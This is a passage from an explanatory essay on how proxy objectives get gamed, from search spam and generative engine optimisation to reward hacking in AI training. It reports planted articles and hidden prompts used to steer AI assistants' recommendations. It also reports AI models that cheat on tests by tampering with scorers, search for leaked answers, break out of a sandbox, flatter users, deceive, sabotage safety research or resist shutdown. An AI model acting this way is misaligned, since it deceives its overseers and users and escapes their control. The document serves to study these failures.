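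The Commission welcomed the change and said it would keep monitoring it, according to InternetUA's *Google пішла на поступки ЄС через політику боротьби зі спамом* (2026). Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Email Notifications For Site Reputation Policy Manual Actions No Longer Impact* (2026) found that Google was still emailing some affected publishers about the change two months after the penalties ended.

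Regulators have some reason not to leave these decisions entirely to Google. In a separate case, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026) found that Google ranks its own shopping, flight, train and lodging services more favourably than it should. But parasite pages can also harm European searchers, and nobody has yet measured how many more of them now appear. Researchers could use the split to find out by running the same English queries from Dublin and Boston, before and after Google penalises a section, and having people judge the results.

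The UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, has instead required Google to announce major changes to its search results, which is partly why Google gave notice of its December core update. Notice helps businesses plan their stock or staffing, and spammers can learn very little about what will change from the date alone. But if an engine had to wait two weeks to fix a trick that publishers were already using, each site that earns $20 a day would take another $280, more than five times the $50 it cost to build.

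## Are answers written by AI gamed in the same way?

A $50 site makes money only if people visit it. A generative engine retrieves several pages and writes one answer from them, usually with citations, so it can use a page without sending anyone there. ChatGPT does this when it searches the web, and Google does it in AI Overviews, the summaries above its ordinary results. Publishers now try to influence these answers through generative engine optimisation (GEO).

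### From question to answer

*GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023) describes how AI answer engines usually work. A language model rewrites the user's question as several simpler searches, a search engine finds pages for each, and another model writes an answer from those pages with citations. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that engines typically narrow down the pages in two stages, first with a quick test such as matching keywords, then by comparing each page's meaning with the query's. Only the few pages that pass both tests reach the model that writes the answer, so a publisher has to get a page into that group and also make the model likely to use it.

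An AI search tool might split the query "best headphones" into separate searches about comfort, battery life and price, so a page can contribute to the answer without ranking for the words the user typed. Ahrefs, a company that sells SEO software, analyzed 4 million AI Overview citations, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overview Citations From Top-Ranking Pages Drop Sharply*. It found that 38% of the cited pages ranked in the top ten for the original query and 31% ranked outside the top hundred. Ahrefs had put the first figure at 76% in an earlier version of the analysis, but it has since become better at detecting citations, so part of the drop may not be real.

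### Making money without visitors

A citation in an AI answer brings in few readers. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by more than a third without making users more satisfied. Ray's *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win* cites a 2025 Pew Research Center study in which users clicked a link inside the AI summary on only 1% of visits.

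This is bad for affiliate pages. Suppose 10,000 people read an answer that cites the headphones page from earlier, and 1% of them click through to it. The page earns $8 from those 100 visitors, compared with $800 if all 10,000 had visited. But if the answer recommends a headphone maker's product and 2% of readers buy a pair, at a profit of $30 each, the headphone maker earns $6,000 even if nobody opens the page behind the recommendation.

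Sellers therefore have more reason than affiliates to game these answers. They want the answer to name their product, and a citation helps them only if it leads the answer to do so.

### The first experiments

Aggarwal and colleagues built a simple generative engine that gave GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, the top five Google results for a query and had it write an answer from them. They had a language model edit one of the five pages, chosen at random, and compared how much of the answer came from that page before and after the edit. They tested nine kinds of edit on 1,000 queries.

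Their main measure is a page's share of the words in the answer, with earlier sentences counting for more. In an answer of four equally long sentences, each citing a different page, the first page would score 35% and the last 17%.

An unedited page scored 19.3% on average, close to the 20% expected by chance with five pages. Adding quotations raised this to 27.2%, adding statistics to 25.2%, and adding references to 24.6%. Keyword stuffing lowered it to 17.7%. On Perplexity, a commercial generative engine, quotations raised the average from 24.1% to 29.1%.

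These edits added quotations and statistics, as a careful writer might, but they didn't require any research, and an invented figure would raise a page's measured visibility as much as a real one. In one of the paper's examples, the model added "a staggering 70% increase" in the use of robots to a page about work, and the page's visibility rose by 65.5%.

Aggarwal and colleagues also edited all five pages at once. When every page added references, the fifth-ranked page's visibility more than doubled, while the first-ranked page's fell by 30%. The five shares always add up to 100%, so a page can gain only if others lose. Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that GEO could help small publishers compete with large ones. But the experiment didn't measure which pages deserved more visibility, and GEO could equally help a careless page that ranked fifth for good reason.

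### When every page makes the same edits

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *C-SEO Bench*, tested similar edits on more than 1,900 queries in six domains, including shopping, news and debates. They measured whether the answer cited the edited page earlier than before. With the model GPT-4o mini, an edit produced a statistically significant gain in only three of 54 cases, all in product recommendations. None of the edits worked with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

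The best edit, adding a summary at the top of the page, moved a shop's product up by an average of 0.36 places. Placing the unedited product description first in the model's input moved it up by 2.77 places. In debates, adding statistics moved the edited page down by 0.8 places. Puerto and colleagues conclude that ordinary SEO, which affects the order in which the model receives pages, still matters more than editing pages for the model. However, they set the order of the pages themselves, so their figure measures the benefit of a perfect ranking but not what a publisher would have to spend to get it.

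They attribute the difference from the earlier results mainly to the measure, since an answer can devote more words to a page without mentioning it sooner. Someone selling headphones probably cares more about coming first, while someone trying to spread a claim may care more about how many words the page gets. Both experiments used models that are now old, so neither is a reliable guide to which edits work today.

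The result about competition is more likely to last. Puerto and colleagues increased the number of pages using the same edit from one to ten and found that the average gain shrank steadily towards zero. One page can move up a list only if another moves down, so the edits cancel out, as they do when the four headphones pages each add 6 points.

Newer tools may do better than these fixed edits. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) introduces AutoGEO, which infers a particular engine's preferences and rewrites pages to match. It outperformed earlier methods without making the engine's answers less useful. But rewriting that is harmless when one publisher does it can still make a signal less informative when many do, as happened in the *CHASE* simulation.

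### Hot dogs and an invented product

A planted page can determine what an AI answer contains. The BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article on a personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs and cited a contest in South Dakota. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain explains that he was checking a tip that a single blog post could change what AI tools tell people. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini repeated the article's claim, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*.

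Gizmodo also notes that almost nobody had ever searched for this topic. The engines had no honest page to compare with Germain's, just as early search engines had few pages to choose from when a publisher stuffed a page with rare words. The test is weak evidence about searches like "best headphones", for which thousands of pages compete.

The second demonstration concerned shopping. On 15 March 2026, China's national consumer-rights broadcast showed a paid service planting articles about a fictitious product. Within days, major AI assistants recommended it as the best in its category. The product had no customers or reputation, so the articles must have caused the recommendations. But a television programme is likely to pick a case that worked, so viewers couldn't tell how often such services fail.

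### A network of 1,985 accounts

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHUNTER*, studied one of these services on a much larger scale. They paid a Chinese GEO company to publish two articles about a fictitious company, and used those articles to identify the first accounts. They then searched for the other brands those accounts promoted, found more accounts promoting the same brands, and repeated the process. They counted an account as part of the network if it promoted several clients, shared titles with other accounts, or posted about a client within a day of at least two others.

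This led to 3,755 accounts on three Chinese platforms. The researchers collected articles from 2,016 of them and set aside 31 genuine news outlets, leaving 1,985 accounts with 466,357 apparent paid placements. The researchers paid for only two articles themselves and inferred that the rest were paid placements. A person who checked 153 articles agreed with the software on 89% of them, though about 77% agreement would be expected by chance because most were promotional.

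The rule for identifying accounts in the network is also uncertain. In a sample of 72 accounts, it accepted 60 of the 65 that a person judged to be in the network, but also 5 of the 7 that the person judged to be ordinary. But the search missed accounts that couldn't be found through a client's name, so the network could be larger than the researchers' count.

Almost all the placements for lesser-known brands promoted ordinary goods and services, such as dehumidifiers, cat food and exam preparation. Many accounts had names like those of news outlets, but on Bilibili, a video platform that also hosts articles, the median account had nine followers. An article could promote a brand without human readers as long as AI assistants retrieved it. On Bilibili, ranked lists and similar buying advice grew from 16% of placements in 2024 to 57% in 2025.

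### What nine assistants cited

In October 2026, Tang and colleagues put questions to nine assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Baidu's Wenxin. Nine of the questions asked for recommendations in categories that the network targeted. The answers cited 1,580 different pages that the team could retrieve. The researchers traced these pages to the network using three tests, each broader than the last.

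| A cited page counts if | All nine assistants | Wenxin |
|---|---|---|
| A network account wrote it | 4.5% | 18% |
| It meets the first test, appears to copy a network article, or has a network account's byline | 7.2% | 22% |
| It meets either test above or names the client | 20% | 38% |

The first test misses copies on other websites, and the last includes honest articles about the client. Removing genuine news outlets and accidental matches lowers the first two overall figures to 3.9% and 5.8%. The questions came from the network's own subjects, so a random sample of questions would produce much smaller shares.

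Wenxin's high figures reflect the sources it cites. More than a quarter of its citations went to Baijiahao, a publishing platform that Baidu also owns. An article there benefits from the platform's standing even though no editor has checked it, much as a rented section of a newspaper's site benefits from the newspaper's name.

One campaign promoted a bicycle brand as the king in a hierarchy of "one king and four queens". Between June 2024 and September 2026, 188 accounts published 1,185 placements naming the brand. Wenxin repeated the hierarchy in two of three answers, and more than half of the references for its answers had the brand or the hierarchy in their titles. Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the promoted brand's "king" title to commercial promotion.

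### Would the answers have named these brands anyway?

The researchers then asked eight assistants about 14 clients with long-running campaigns. The answers named the client 52% of the time and the leading brand in the same category 68% of the time. This comparison can't show whether the campaigns brought little-known brands close to the leaders.

Measuring the effect of the placements requires knowing how often the answers would have named the clients without the placements. The leaders' 68% doesn't provide this, because it measures how often assistants name a different and usually better-known company. For example, a bicycle brand might already be popular enough to appear in half of all answers. If it bought a thousand articles and still appeared in half, the articles would look successful even though they had no effect.

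The clients' results also varied widely. Answers named the client at least 79% of the time in five categories and at most 17% of the time in four. Clients with more placements did not appear more often, either among these 14 or in a separate test of 40 others. This doesn't prove that placements are useless, since a few articles might be enough and struggling brands might buy more placements.

In the earlier set of questions, answers named the client 59% of the time when they cited a page that named it and 15% of the time when they didn't. Successful placements would produce this gap, but so would ordinary popularity, because a popular brand appears on more pages and in more answers. A better test would be to publish articles about a random half of a group of similar, little-known brands and compare the answers. The Chinese broadcast came close to this, but with only one product.

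The ChatGPT and Gemini results are also limited because the researchers reached both assistants through programming interfaces that used older models. People using the latest versions may have seen different answers.

### How the network responded to exposure

The March 2026 broadcast used ranked lists as its main example, and the network then published fewer of them. On the network's main Bilibili accounts, the share of placements titled as rankings fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026. The share titled as a buyer's question, such as which brand of liver tablets is best, rose from 14% to 22%. The number of accounts publishing placements each month did not fall.

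The bicycle campaign kept publishing rankings for longer. From March to August, 87 of its 118 placements were rankings. In the first days of September, 71 of 80 took other forms, such as articles that called rankings or AI answers misleading and then gave the client's "real" standing. Most of these came from accounts that already worked for the client.

The switch coincided with a bulletin from China's internet regulator that called malicious GEO marketing a form of data poisoning. Tang and colleagues can't tell whether the network was avoiding enforcement or its clients had asked for something different. Either way, a filter that looked only for rankings would have missed most of the new articles.

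### Publishers who rank themselves first

Companies outside China use a similar method on their own websites. For example, a software company publishes a list of the best products in its category and puts its own product first. Ray, in *Is Google Finally Cracking Down on Self-Promotional Listicles?*, calls this one of the most common tactics for gaining visibility in AI search.

Ray, the SEO consultant, tested whether this works by collecting AI Overviews for 100 business queries, such as "best help desk software", on three dates between April and June 2026. The answers cited self-promotional lists 323 times, but in 224 of those cases (69%) they did not recommend the company that had written the list. They often recommended better-known rivals that the list also mentioned. For "best survey software", the answer cited two lists by Pollfish, left out Pollfish, and recommended four of the competitors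 Pollfish had named.

*Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that citations of such lists in AI Overviews had fallen 38% by October. Ray's measurement again covered 100 business software queries, and the share of answers that cited a list but left out its publisher had reached 83%. This fits Ray's view that Google changed how it treats these lists, but citations could also have fallen because companies deleted their lists or other sites published better pages. Ray also has a financial interest in a crackdown because she advises companies that have lost traffic.

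A brand's own list can have an effect even if answers usually leave the brand out. *Self-ranked brands gain AI recommendations from 4% to 7%, Scrunch finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that answers mentioned a brand 39% of the time when they cited its own list and 19% of the time otherwise. They recommended the brand only 7% of the time when they cited the list, compared with 4% otherwise. This result and Ray's can both be right, because a tactic that nearly doubles a small chance still fails most of the time.

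Ahrefs' *9 AI Search Myths, Debunked by 15 Million Data Points*, a sponsored article, describes an experiment involving 34 published self-promotional lists and 9,886 answers from four AI assistants. For a list promoting Ahrefs' own conference, 43% of the answers recommended a competitor's event instead. Such lists can help rivals in a way that keyword-stuffed pages did not, because a list of ten products gives an assistant nine alternatives to the publisher's own.

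The evidence from ordinary search is mixed too. Ray found that dozens of sites with many such lists had begun losing search traffic around 20 January 2026. *Has Google demoted listicles?* (Indig, 2026) used 5.32 million search results to question how general the decline was. *Vendor listicles gain 38% median traffic since Google's January demotion* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the median vendor list in Indig's study had gained traffic since January. The sites Ray studied had often published hundreds of lists along with other mass-produced pages, so their losses may be weak evidence about a company with one list.

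### Rules for AI answers

Google named AI answers in its spam policies in May 2026, but PPC Land stressed that this introduced no new rules. Sites that try to manipulate the answers may rank lower or disappear from Google's results, the same penalties as for other spam.

Google's guide to generative AI features also warns publishers against making a separate page for every variation of a search to manipulate rankings or AI answers. This has become more tempting since search engines began splitting one question into several searches. A publisher with separate pages about headphones for swimming, running and small ears may now supply part of the answer to someone who only typed "best headphones".

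A penalty works best against a company that publishes on its own site. If the company pays for articles on accounts it doesn't own, Google can demote those articles, but the company's own pages may keep their rankings. Google's policy doesn't apply to ChatGPT or Wenxin, so their operators have to deal with the same articles themselves.

### What a citation can prove

Citations should help readers check an AI answer, but the cited pages don't always support it. Xu and colleagues split AI Overviews into 98,020 separate claims and compared them with the pages they cited. The pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% of the claims, and another 7% of the claims didn't appear in the text the researchers could retrieve. Answers that cited more credible sites did not reflect those sites noticeably more accurately.

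An answer that accurately reflects its sources can still be wrong if the sources are wrong. Wenxin's claim about the bicycle king matched its sources, which contained the network's claim, so checking the answer against its citations would not have revealed the error.

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. A detector classified about 16% of the sources the chatbots cited as AI-generated. As with machine-written sites in ordinary search results, that doesn't make the pages low-value. It also doesn't show whether someone paid for them, which Tang and colleagues could find out only by looking at many accounts together.

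### From lists to mentions

Much of this repeats the history of web search. Self-promotional lists seem to have worked well while few companies published them. They then spread quickly, and Google appears to have reduced their effect. The Chinese network changed its titles after the broadcast, just as spammers changed their pages after earlier search filters. The corrections are also incomplete, since some lists still help their publishers.

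One difference is that people who read an AI answer don't have to open the page it draws on. In ordinary search, someone who finds a poor page can go back and choose another, and the engine can use that behavior to improve its rankings. Someone who reads "the best road bike is brand X" in an AI answer never sees that the claim came from an account with nine followers. If they buy the bike and dislike it, the engine will probably never be able to trace the bad recommendation to a particular article.

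Another difference is that a page can contain instructions for the model as well as information for readers. Keyword stuffing could inflate a word count, but it couldn't give the search engine instructions. Wen and colleagues cite a Microsoft report on companies that hid prompts in "Summarize with AI" links to make assistants recommend the companies.

Ray found that the brands engines recommended tended to be those that many other sites mentioned and linked to. This reliance on other sites instead of a company's own claims may be the most familiar part, because Google similarly relied on links in its early years, and publishers responded by buying them. Companies can now buy mentions, and the Chinese network already sells them in bulk.

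Tang and colleagues recommend that AI companies treat pages from a coordinated group of accounts as one source. If 188 accounts praise the same bicycle, an engine that detected the group would count their praise once. The group's operators could respond by varying the articles more and publishing them further apart, which would cost more and make the group harder to detect.

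## What does search show about proxy objectives in general?

The campaign that praised one bicycle from 188 accounts and the one that linked to J.C. Penney's dresses from 2,015 pages exploited the same weakness, 15 years apart. In 2010, Alexandros Marinos, then a doctoral student, used Google to describe the general pattern, which he called "optimization by proxy". It is impractical for a program to measure what its owner wants, so it measures something that usually goes with it. People who control part of the data then produce what the program measures without providing what the owner wants.

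Marinos compares Google to newly hatched herring gulls, which peck at a parent's beak to be fed. The ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen found that chicks reacted more strongly to a long, thin red stick with stripes at the tip than to a real gull. Relying on such features to find a beak works in nature because nobody gains by faking them. Links worked for Google for much the same reason, until website owners learned that links could raise their rankings.

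A proxy that tracks a goal under ordinary conditions may stop tracking it when there is pressure to raise the proxy. The goal might still rise with the proxy but more slowly, stop rising, or fall.

mathbabe's *The endgame for PageRank* (2014) draws a stronger lesson, that gaming separates a proxy from its meaning entirely, and that the remedy is to give it up for something much closer to what you care about. Google's continued use of PageRank counts against the first part. The remedy is reasonable but incomplete, because clicks and raters' scores are closer to user benefit than links are, and publishers game those too.

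### Goals with something left out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that under certain conditions a proxy that leaves out part of a goal must eventually do harm. One example is a system that recommends videos or articles. Its designer wants to maximise the sum of four values: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four values can't add up to more than 100. Revenue and engagement are the easiest to measure, so the system maximises only those two.

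Suppose no value can go below zero, and the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being but little of the other two.

| | Start | Early | Later | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue and engagement, each | 1 | 5 | 7 | 7.07 |
| Diversity and well-being, each | 7 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Proxy (sum of the first two) | 2 | 10 | 14 | 14.1 |
| Goal (sum of all four) | 16 | 20 | 16 | 14.1 |

As the proxy rises, the goal at first rises too, from 16 to 20. The system then keeps taking attention away from diversity and well-being until the designer is worse off than at the start, even though the proxy has risen the whole time.

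The proof assumes that people want more of every attribute, that resources are limited, that the proxy omits at least one attribute, and that the system raises the proxy as far as it can. If the system settles at that maximum, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the system could raise the proxy further by moving resources from an omitted attribute to a measured one.

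That alone doesn't make the outcome bad, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition called compactness. It means roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, the loss can be arbitrarily large if some omitted attribute can fall low enough.

The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that the argument depends heavily on this proviso. In Neth's example the goal is x + y, the proxy is x alone, neither can go below zero, and resources limit 2^x + 2^y to 20. Maximising the proxy gives x = 4.25 and y = 0. Someone who started with 3 of each drops from 6 to 4.25, but someone who started with 2 of each gains slightly, from 4 to 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. It also excludes any goal with a limit on how bad things can get, and proxies can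 fail for those goals too.

Neth proposes a simpler condition under which maximising the proxy must eventually leave people worse off. The condition is that the world currently has more than the minimum of some omitted attribute, and that every possible world with the minimum of it is worse than the current one. The person who starts with 3 of each meets this condition, but the person who starts with 2 does not.

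Search fits the model fairly well if the limited resource is a publisher's budget. A publisher with $2,000 can test headphones or buy links, but can't spend the same money on both. Links aren't part of what readers want, while revenue was part of what the designer wanted. Neth points out, however, that the result about omitted attributes also covers proxies like links. The model fits less well at the extreme, because publishers stop buying links when the next one costs more than it earns, usually long before they have driven everything else to its minimum.

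Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the owner can avoid the loss by changing the proxy as conditions change, or by switching the system off. If the system wastes nothing, the owner can have it work on whichever attributes currently matter most, stop it after a short time and choose again. Neth replies that knowing how much each attribute matters requires the measurements that proxies were supposed to replace. Neth instead suggests watching whether things are getting better or worse and stopping the system when they get worse, which requires less information.

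### A proxy under measured pressure

Researchers can increase the pressure on a reward model by a known amount and record what happens, which neither publishers nor search companies can do with a ranking signal. A reward model is a program that learns from people's comparisons of pairs of answers to predict which answer they would prefer. Developers use its score as a proxy for what people want. They can use reinforcement learning, which trains a language model to earn higher scores, or best-of-n selection, in which the model writes n answers and the user gets the one with the highest score, much as if a small search engine showed only its first result.

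In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a proxy objective can diverge from the true one when it is optimized. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges and treated its score as the true reward. They then trained smaller reward models as proxies, using 100,000 of the large model's comparisons, with a tenth held back for testing.

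They measured pressure by KL divergence, which expresses how much the probabilities of different answers have shifted from those of the starting model. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward followed

true reward = d × (a − b × d)

where a sets how fast the reward rises at first and b how soon it turns down. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the reward peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and returns to zero when d is 10.

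Those values are only an illustration, and best-of-n would need about 200 billion answers to reach a d of 5. Choosing from 1,000 answers gives a d of 2.4, and choosing from 60,000, the most that Gao and colleagues tried, gives 3.2. If b is 0.2, however, the peak moves to a d of 2.5, which takes only about 1,400 answers, and the highest true reward is half as large. Larger proxy models had a lower b, so developers could optimize against them further before the true reward fell.

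Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law, in which a relationship fails outside its usual range. For instance, if longer answers are generally better in the reward model's training data, the model may learn to score longer answers higher, and selection then favours answers that are far too long. The formula for reinforcement learning has log d in place of the second d. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula describes training methods that have no separate reward model, so the problem persists without an explicit score.

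The experiment leaves out one source of error because the "human" was also a reward model. Real people sometimes prefer an answer that only appears to do what they want, and comparisons with the large model could not reveal this error.

### Limiting the distance

Developers often try to prevent over-optimisation by penalising a model for moving far from its starting point. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can fail completely when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, which means that enormous errors are rare but much more likely than they would be under a normal distribution.

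Suppose one answer in a million gets 10,000 points more than it deserves. A model that learns to give such answers once in a thousand times raises its average score by about 10 points, though its other answers are no better than before. Its KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.006, compared with 0.19 for choosing the better of two answers, so even a strict limit on KL divergence would allow this change. A large link farm can cause a similar error in PageRank.

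When errors are light-tailed and unrelated to the true reward, the penalty works, and gradually loosening it lets the true reward rise without limit. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text sequences with unusually high scores, but the ones they found would have required a large divergence for almost no reward.

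This is reassuring about heavy tails but not about reward models in general. Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall, which can't happen if the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to the true reward. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are related to the true reward, so the answers a reward model overrates most tend to be bad. Capping every score, the way BM25 caps word counts, removes the enormous errors but not this relationship.

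### Approval in place of clicks

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that such ratings can favour agreeable answers and that the new reward had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

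Thumbs-up ratings, like clicks, are easy to collect in large numbers, but people give them before they can know whether the advice was good. Someone who is told that their business plan is brilliant may press thumbs-up that afternoon and lose money on the plan the following year.

OpenAI's pre-release checks were also mostly of this kind. The results of its standard tests and of a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and went ahead with the release. Google's live experiments with clickbait were misleading in the same way.

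Nobody outside OpenAI was trying to game the ratings. Jeffrey Ladish of the AI research nonprofit Palisade Research describes the general difficulty with AI models in NDTV's *Leading AI Models Cheat But Don't See It As Wrongdoing*: "We reward them on the basis of what looks good to us".

### Models that cheat on tests

AI models can sometimes pass the automated checks on programming tasks without doing the tasks, which researchers call reward hacking. This happens even though these checks seem to be a better proxy than approval, since software can test whether a program runs and gives the right answer. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gave OpenAI's model o3 a task that asked for faster code. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 wrote a program that found the correct answer in the scoring software's memory, returned it, and disabled the software's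 timer.

How often this happened depended heavily on the task. o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks, but METR counted 39 cases in 128 runs on a set of research tasks, including all 21 runs of one task. The research tasks were probably harder, and they also gave the model access to the whole scoring function, which may have made it easier to bypass.

Misunderstanding the user's intent doesn't explain much of this behavior. After o3 planned the trick with the timer, METR asked it ten times whether the plan was what the user intended, and it answered no every time. On the task where METR tried telling o3 not to cheat, the instruction made almost no difference.

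Several groups tested newer models in 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave five models computer security tasks, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The Center for AI Safety hid an answer file in each task of its CheatBench, as 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ* reports. The security company Gray Swan published results that TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* cover. A fourth test, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), gave models tools and counted exploits.

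| Test | Lowest rate of cheating | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5) | 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) |
| AISI | 7.8% (Claude Mythos Preview) | 14.1% (GPT-5.4) |
| CheatBench | 48.2% (OpenAI's Astra) | 81.5% (Grok 4.6) |
| Gray Swan | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |

No single rate describes how much AI models cheat, because the tests differ in how they define cheating and how tempting they make it. CheatBench never told the models not to use the hidden file, so some of what it counts as cheating is arguable. But models differ enough on the same test to show that cheating isn't inevitable. AISI found no clear link between cheating and ability, and attributes the differences largely to how developers train their models.

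Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested nine models on 20 hard programming tasks and made sure the answers could not be found. Nearly all the models searched for them anyway, first in the project's history and then across the whole computer. They rarely did so on the easier tasks. Gui attributes the habit to training environments where the answers did leak. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, which made only one search, which Gui regards as ordinary engineering.

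This behavior can also extend beyond a test. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of an isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to NDTV's account of OpenAI's analysis, the models were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity problem.

### Where the comparison with search breaks down

In search, outsiders change the pages that a ranker scores, whereas training changes the scored model itself. A publisher learns slowly, by watching where a few pages rank, and may never find out which change helped. Training scores a great many of the model's attempts and strengthens whatever scored well, so it can find a flaw in the scorer that no person has noticed.

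A model can also learn to exploit a proxy without anyone having a motive, because training can reinforce a trick that first appeared by accident. Paul Haahr's remark that intent doesn't really matter applies even better to models than to publishers.

A search company that corrects its ranking formula can put an honest headphones page back in first place, because the page is still on the web. But correcting the reward used to train a model may not bring back its old answers. OpenAI could undo its GPT-4o update quickly because it still had the earlier version.

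In other ways the developer has the easier job. A developer can retrain its own model, examine it before release and withdraw every copy in a hosted service at once. The very low rates in Gray Swan's test suggest that some developers have used this control well. Google has no such control over the world's publishers, and those who profit from gaming its rankings remain free to try again.

Penalising cheating can encourage better-hidden cheating, both in search and in AI training. When Google penalised crude link farms, spammers had reason to build ones that looked natural. METR warns that developers who penalise the reward hacking a monitor detects may train models to cheat in ways the monitor misses. METR suggests fixing the flaw in the scoring function instead, which is closer to lowering the weight of a ranking signal than to penalising a site.

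A model that learns to game one objective can start to misbehave in other ways, which doesn't usually happen to publishers who game a ranking signal. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave a model hints about how to cheat, then trained it in programming environments. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to deceive people and sabotage safety research, though nobody had trained it to do either. It did much less of both when it was told during training that cheating was allowed. Anthropic theorizes that the model then had no reason to connect cheating with wrongdoing in general.

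### Would gaming end without outside checks?

Even without outside checks, costs and competition can stop gaming from growing, but the signal may be no more informative afterwards.

In the reward-model experiments, the proxy's score kept rising after the true reward had started to fall, so an engineer who saw only the proxy's score would have had no reason to stop. Gao and colleagues knew where the true reward peaked because they could check it with the large model that stood in for a person. They calculate that collecting fresh comparisons between rounds of training should raise the final reward, but they didn't test this.

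Search companies can consult raters, and their users can leave for rivals. People disagree about how much users and rivals constrain them. Unsung's *The focus on optimization was a time-limited social fact* quotes an essay by Dave Karpf, who argues that Google's results have got worse and that this doesn't hurt the company because it no longer has to fear competitors. The court's finding that Google monopolised the search market partly supports this. But Karpf offers no measurements in the quoted passage, and Google's own data showed that people searched more when its quality score was higher. Google can therefore have a reason to care about quality even if few users ever switch.

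AI developers also have raters, rivals and users, as well as outside testers such as METR and AISI. Users' complaints led OpenAI to withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update within days. Flattery is easy to notice in a conversation, but recognising a cheat in a long program can take an expert who reads the code closely. Asking the model isn't enough either, because models in AISI's tests described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

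The checks also assume that someone can act on a bad result. Neth notes that advice to stop when things get worse depends on AI systems letting people switch them off, which they might not always do. Neth finds some evidence that current models resist shutdown, but thinks it unclear how much of this is role-play. A search company faces no such resistance when it removes a ranking signal.

### Proxies that hold up

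Marinos assumed that a proxy that is easy to compute is also easy to fake, but mentioned an exception for puzzles whose solutions are very hard to find but quick for anyone to check. Checking the rows, columns and boxes of a completed sudoku takes a minute, for example, and only a correct solution passes. The proxy fails only if someone can tamper with the checker, as o3 did, or if the puzzle wasn't what people wanted solved.

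Few qualities of a headphones review are like that, so an engine has to combine imperfect measures. One suggestion on the page of *Beyond Optimization by Proxy*, Marinos's follow-up essay, is to multiply measures instead of adding them, so that a high value on one can't make up for a tiny value on another. In the earlier example, a day of testing earned 3 points each for photographs and measurements, while a day of faking with better software could earn 7 points for either. Faking only photographs gives a sum of 7, which beats the tester's 6, but a product of 0, which loses to the tester's 9. Multiplying therefore stops a publisher from winning by faking only one measure, but a publisher who spends half a day faking each still wins, with 3.5 × 3.5 = 12.25.

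More evidence can also make a proxy more reliable under optimization. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show in a mathematical model that the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons the reward model learned from, whichever is smaller. Optimizing beyond what the comparisons can support brings no further gain and risks reducing true reward.

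They tested this with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again using a large reward model in place of people. The highest true reward rose with the amount of data almost exactly as predicted, though a plain logarithm fitted nearly as well for the smallest proxy. In the rough formula, 500 times as many comparisons raise the achievable gain by only about 40%.

How well a score works also depends on who is being scored, and one that fairly measures people who mostly want to do the task can be a poor measure of a system trained to raise scores. METR paid people to attempt the same tasks as the models, with more money for higher scores, and knows of only one who cheated the way o3 did. People had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

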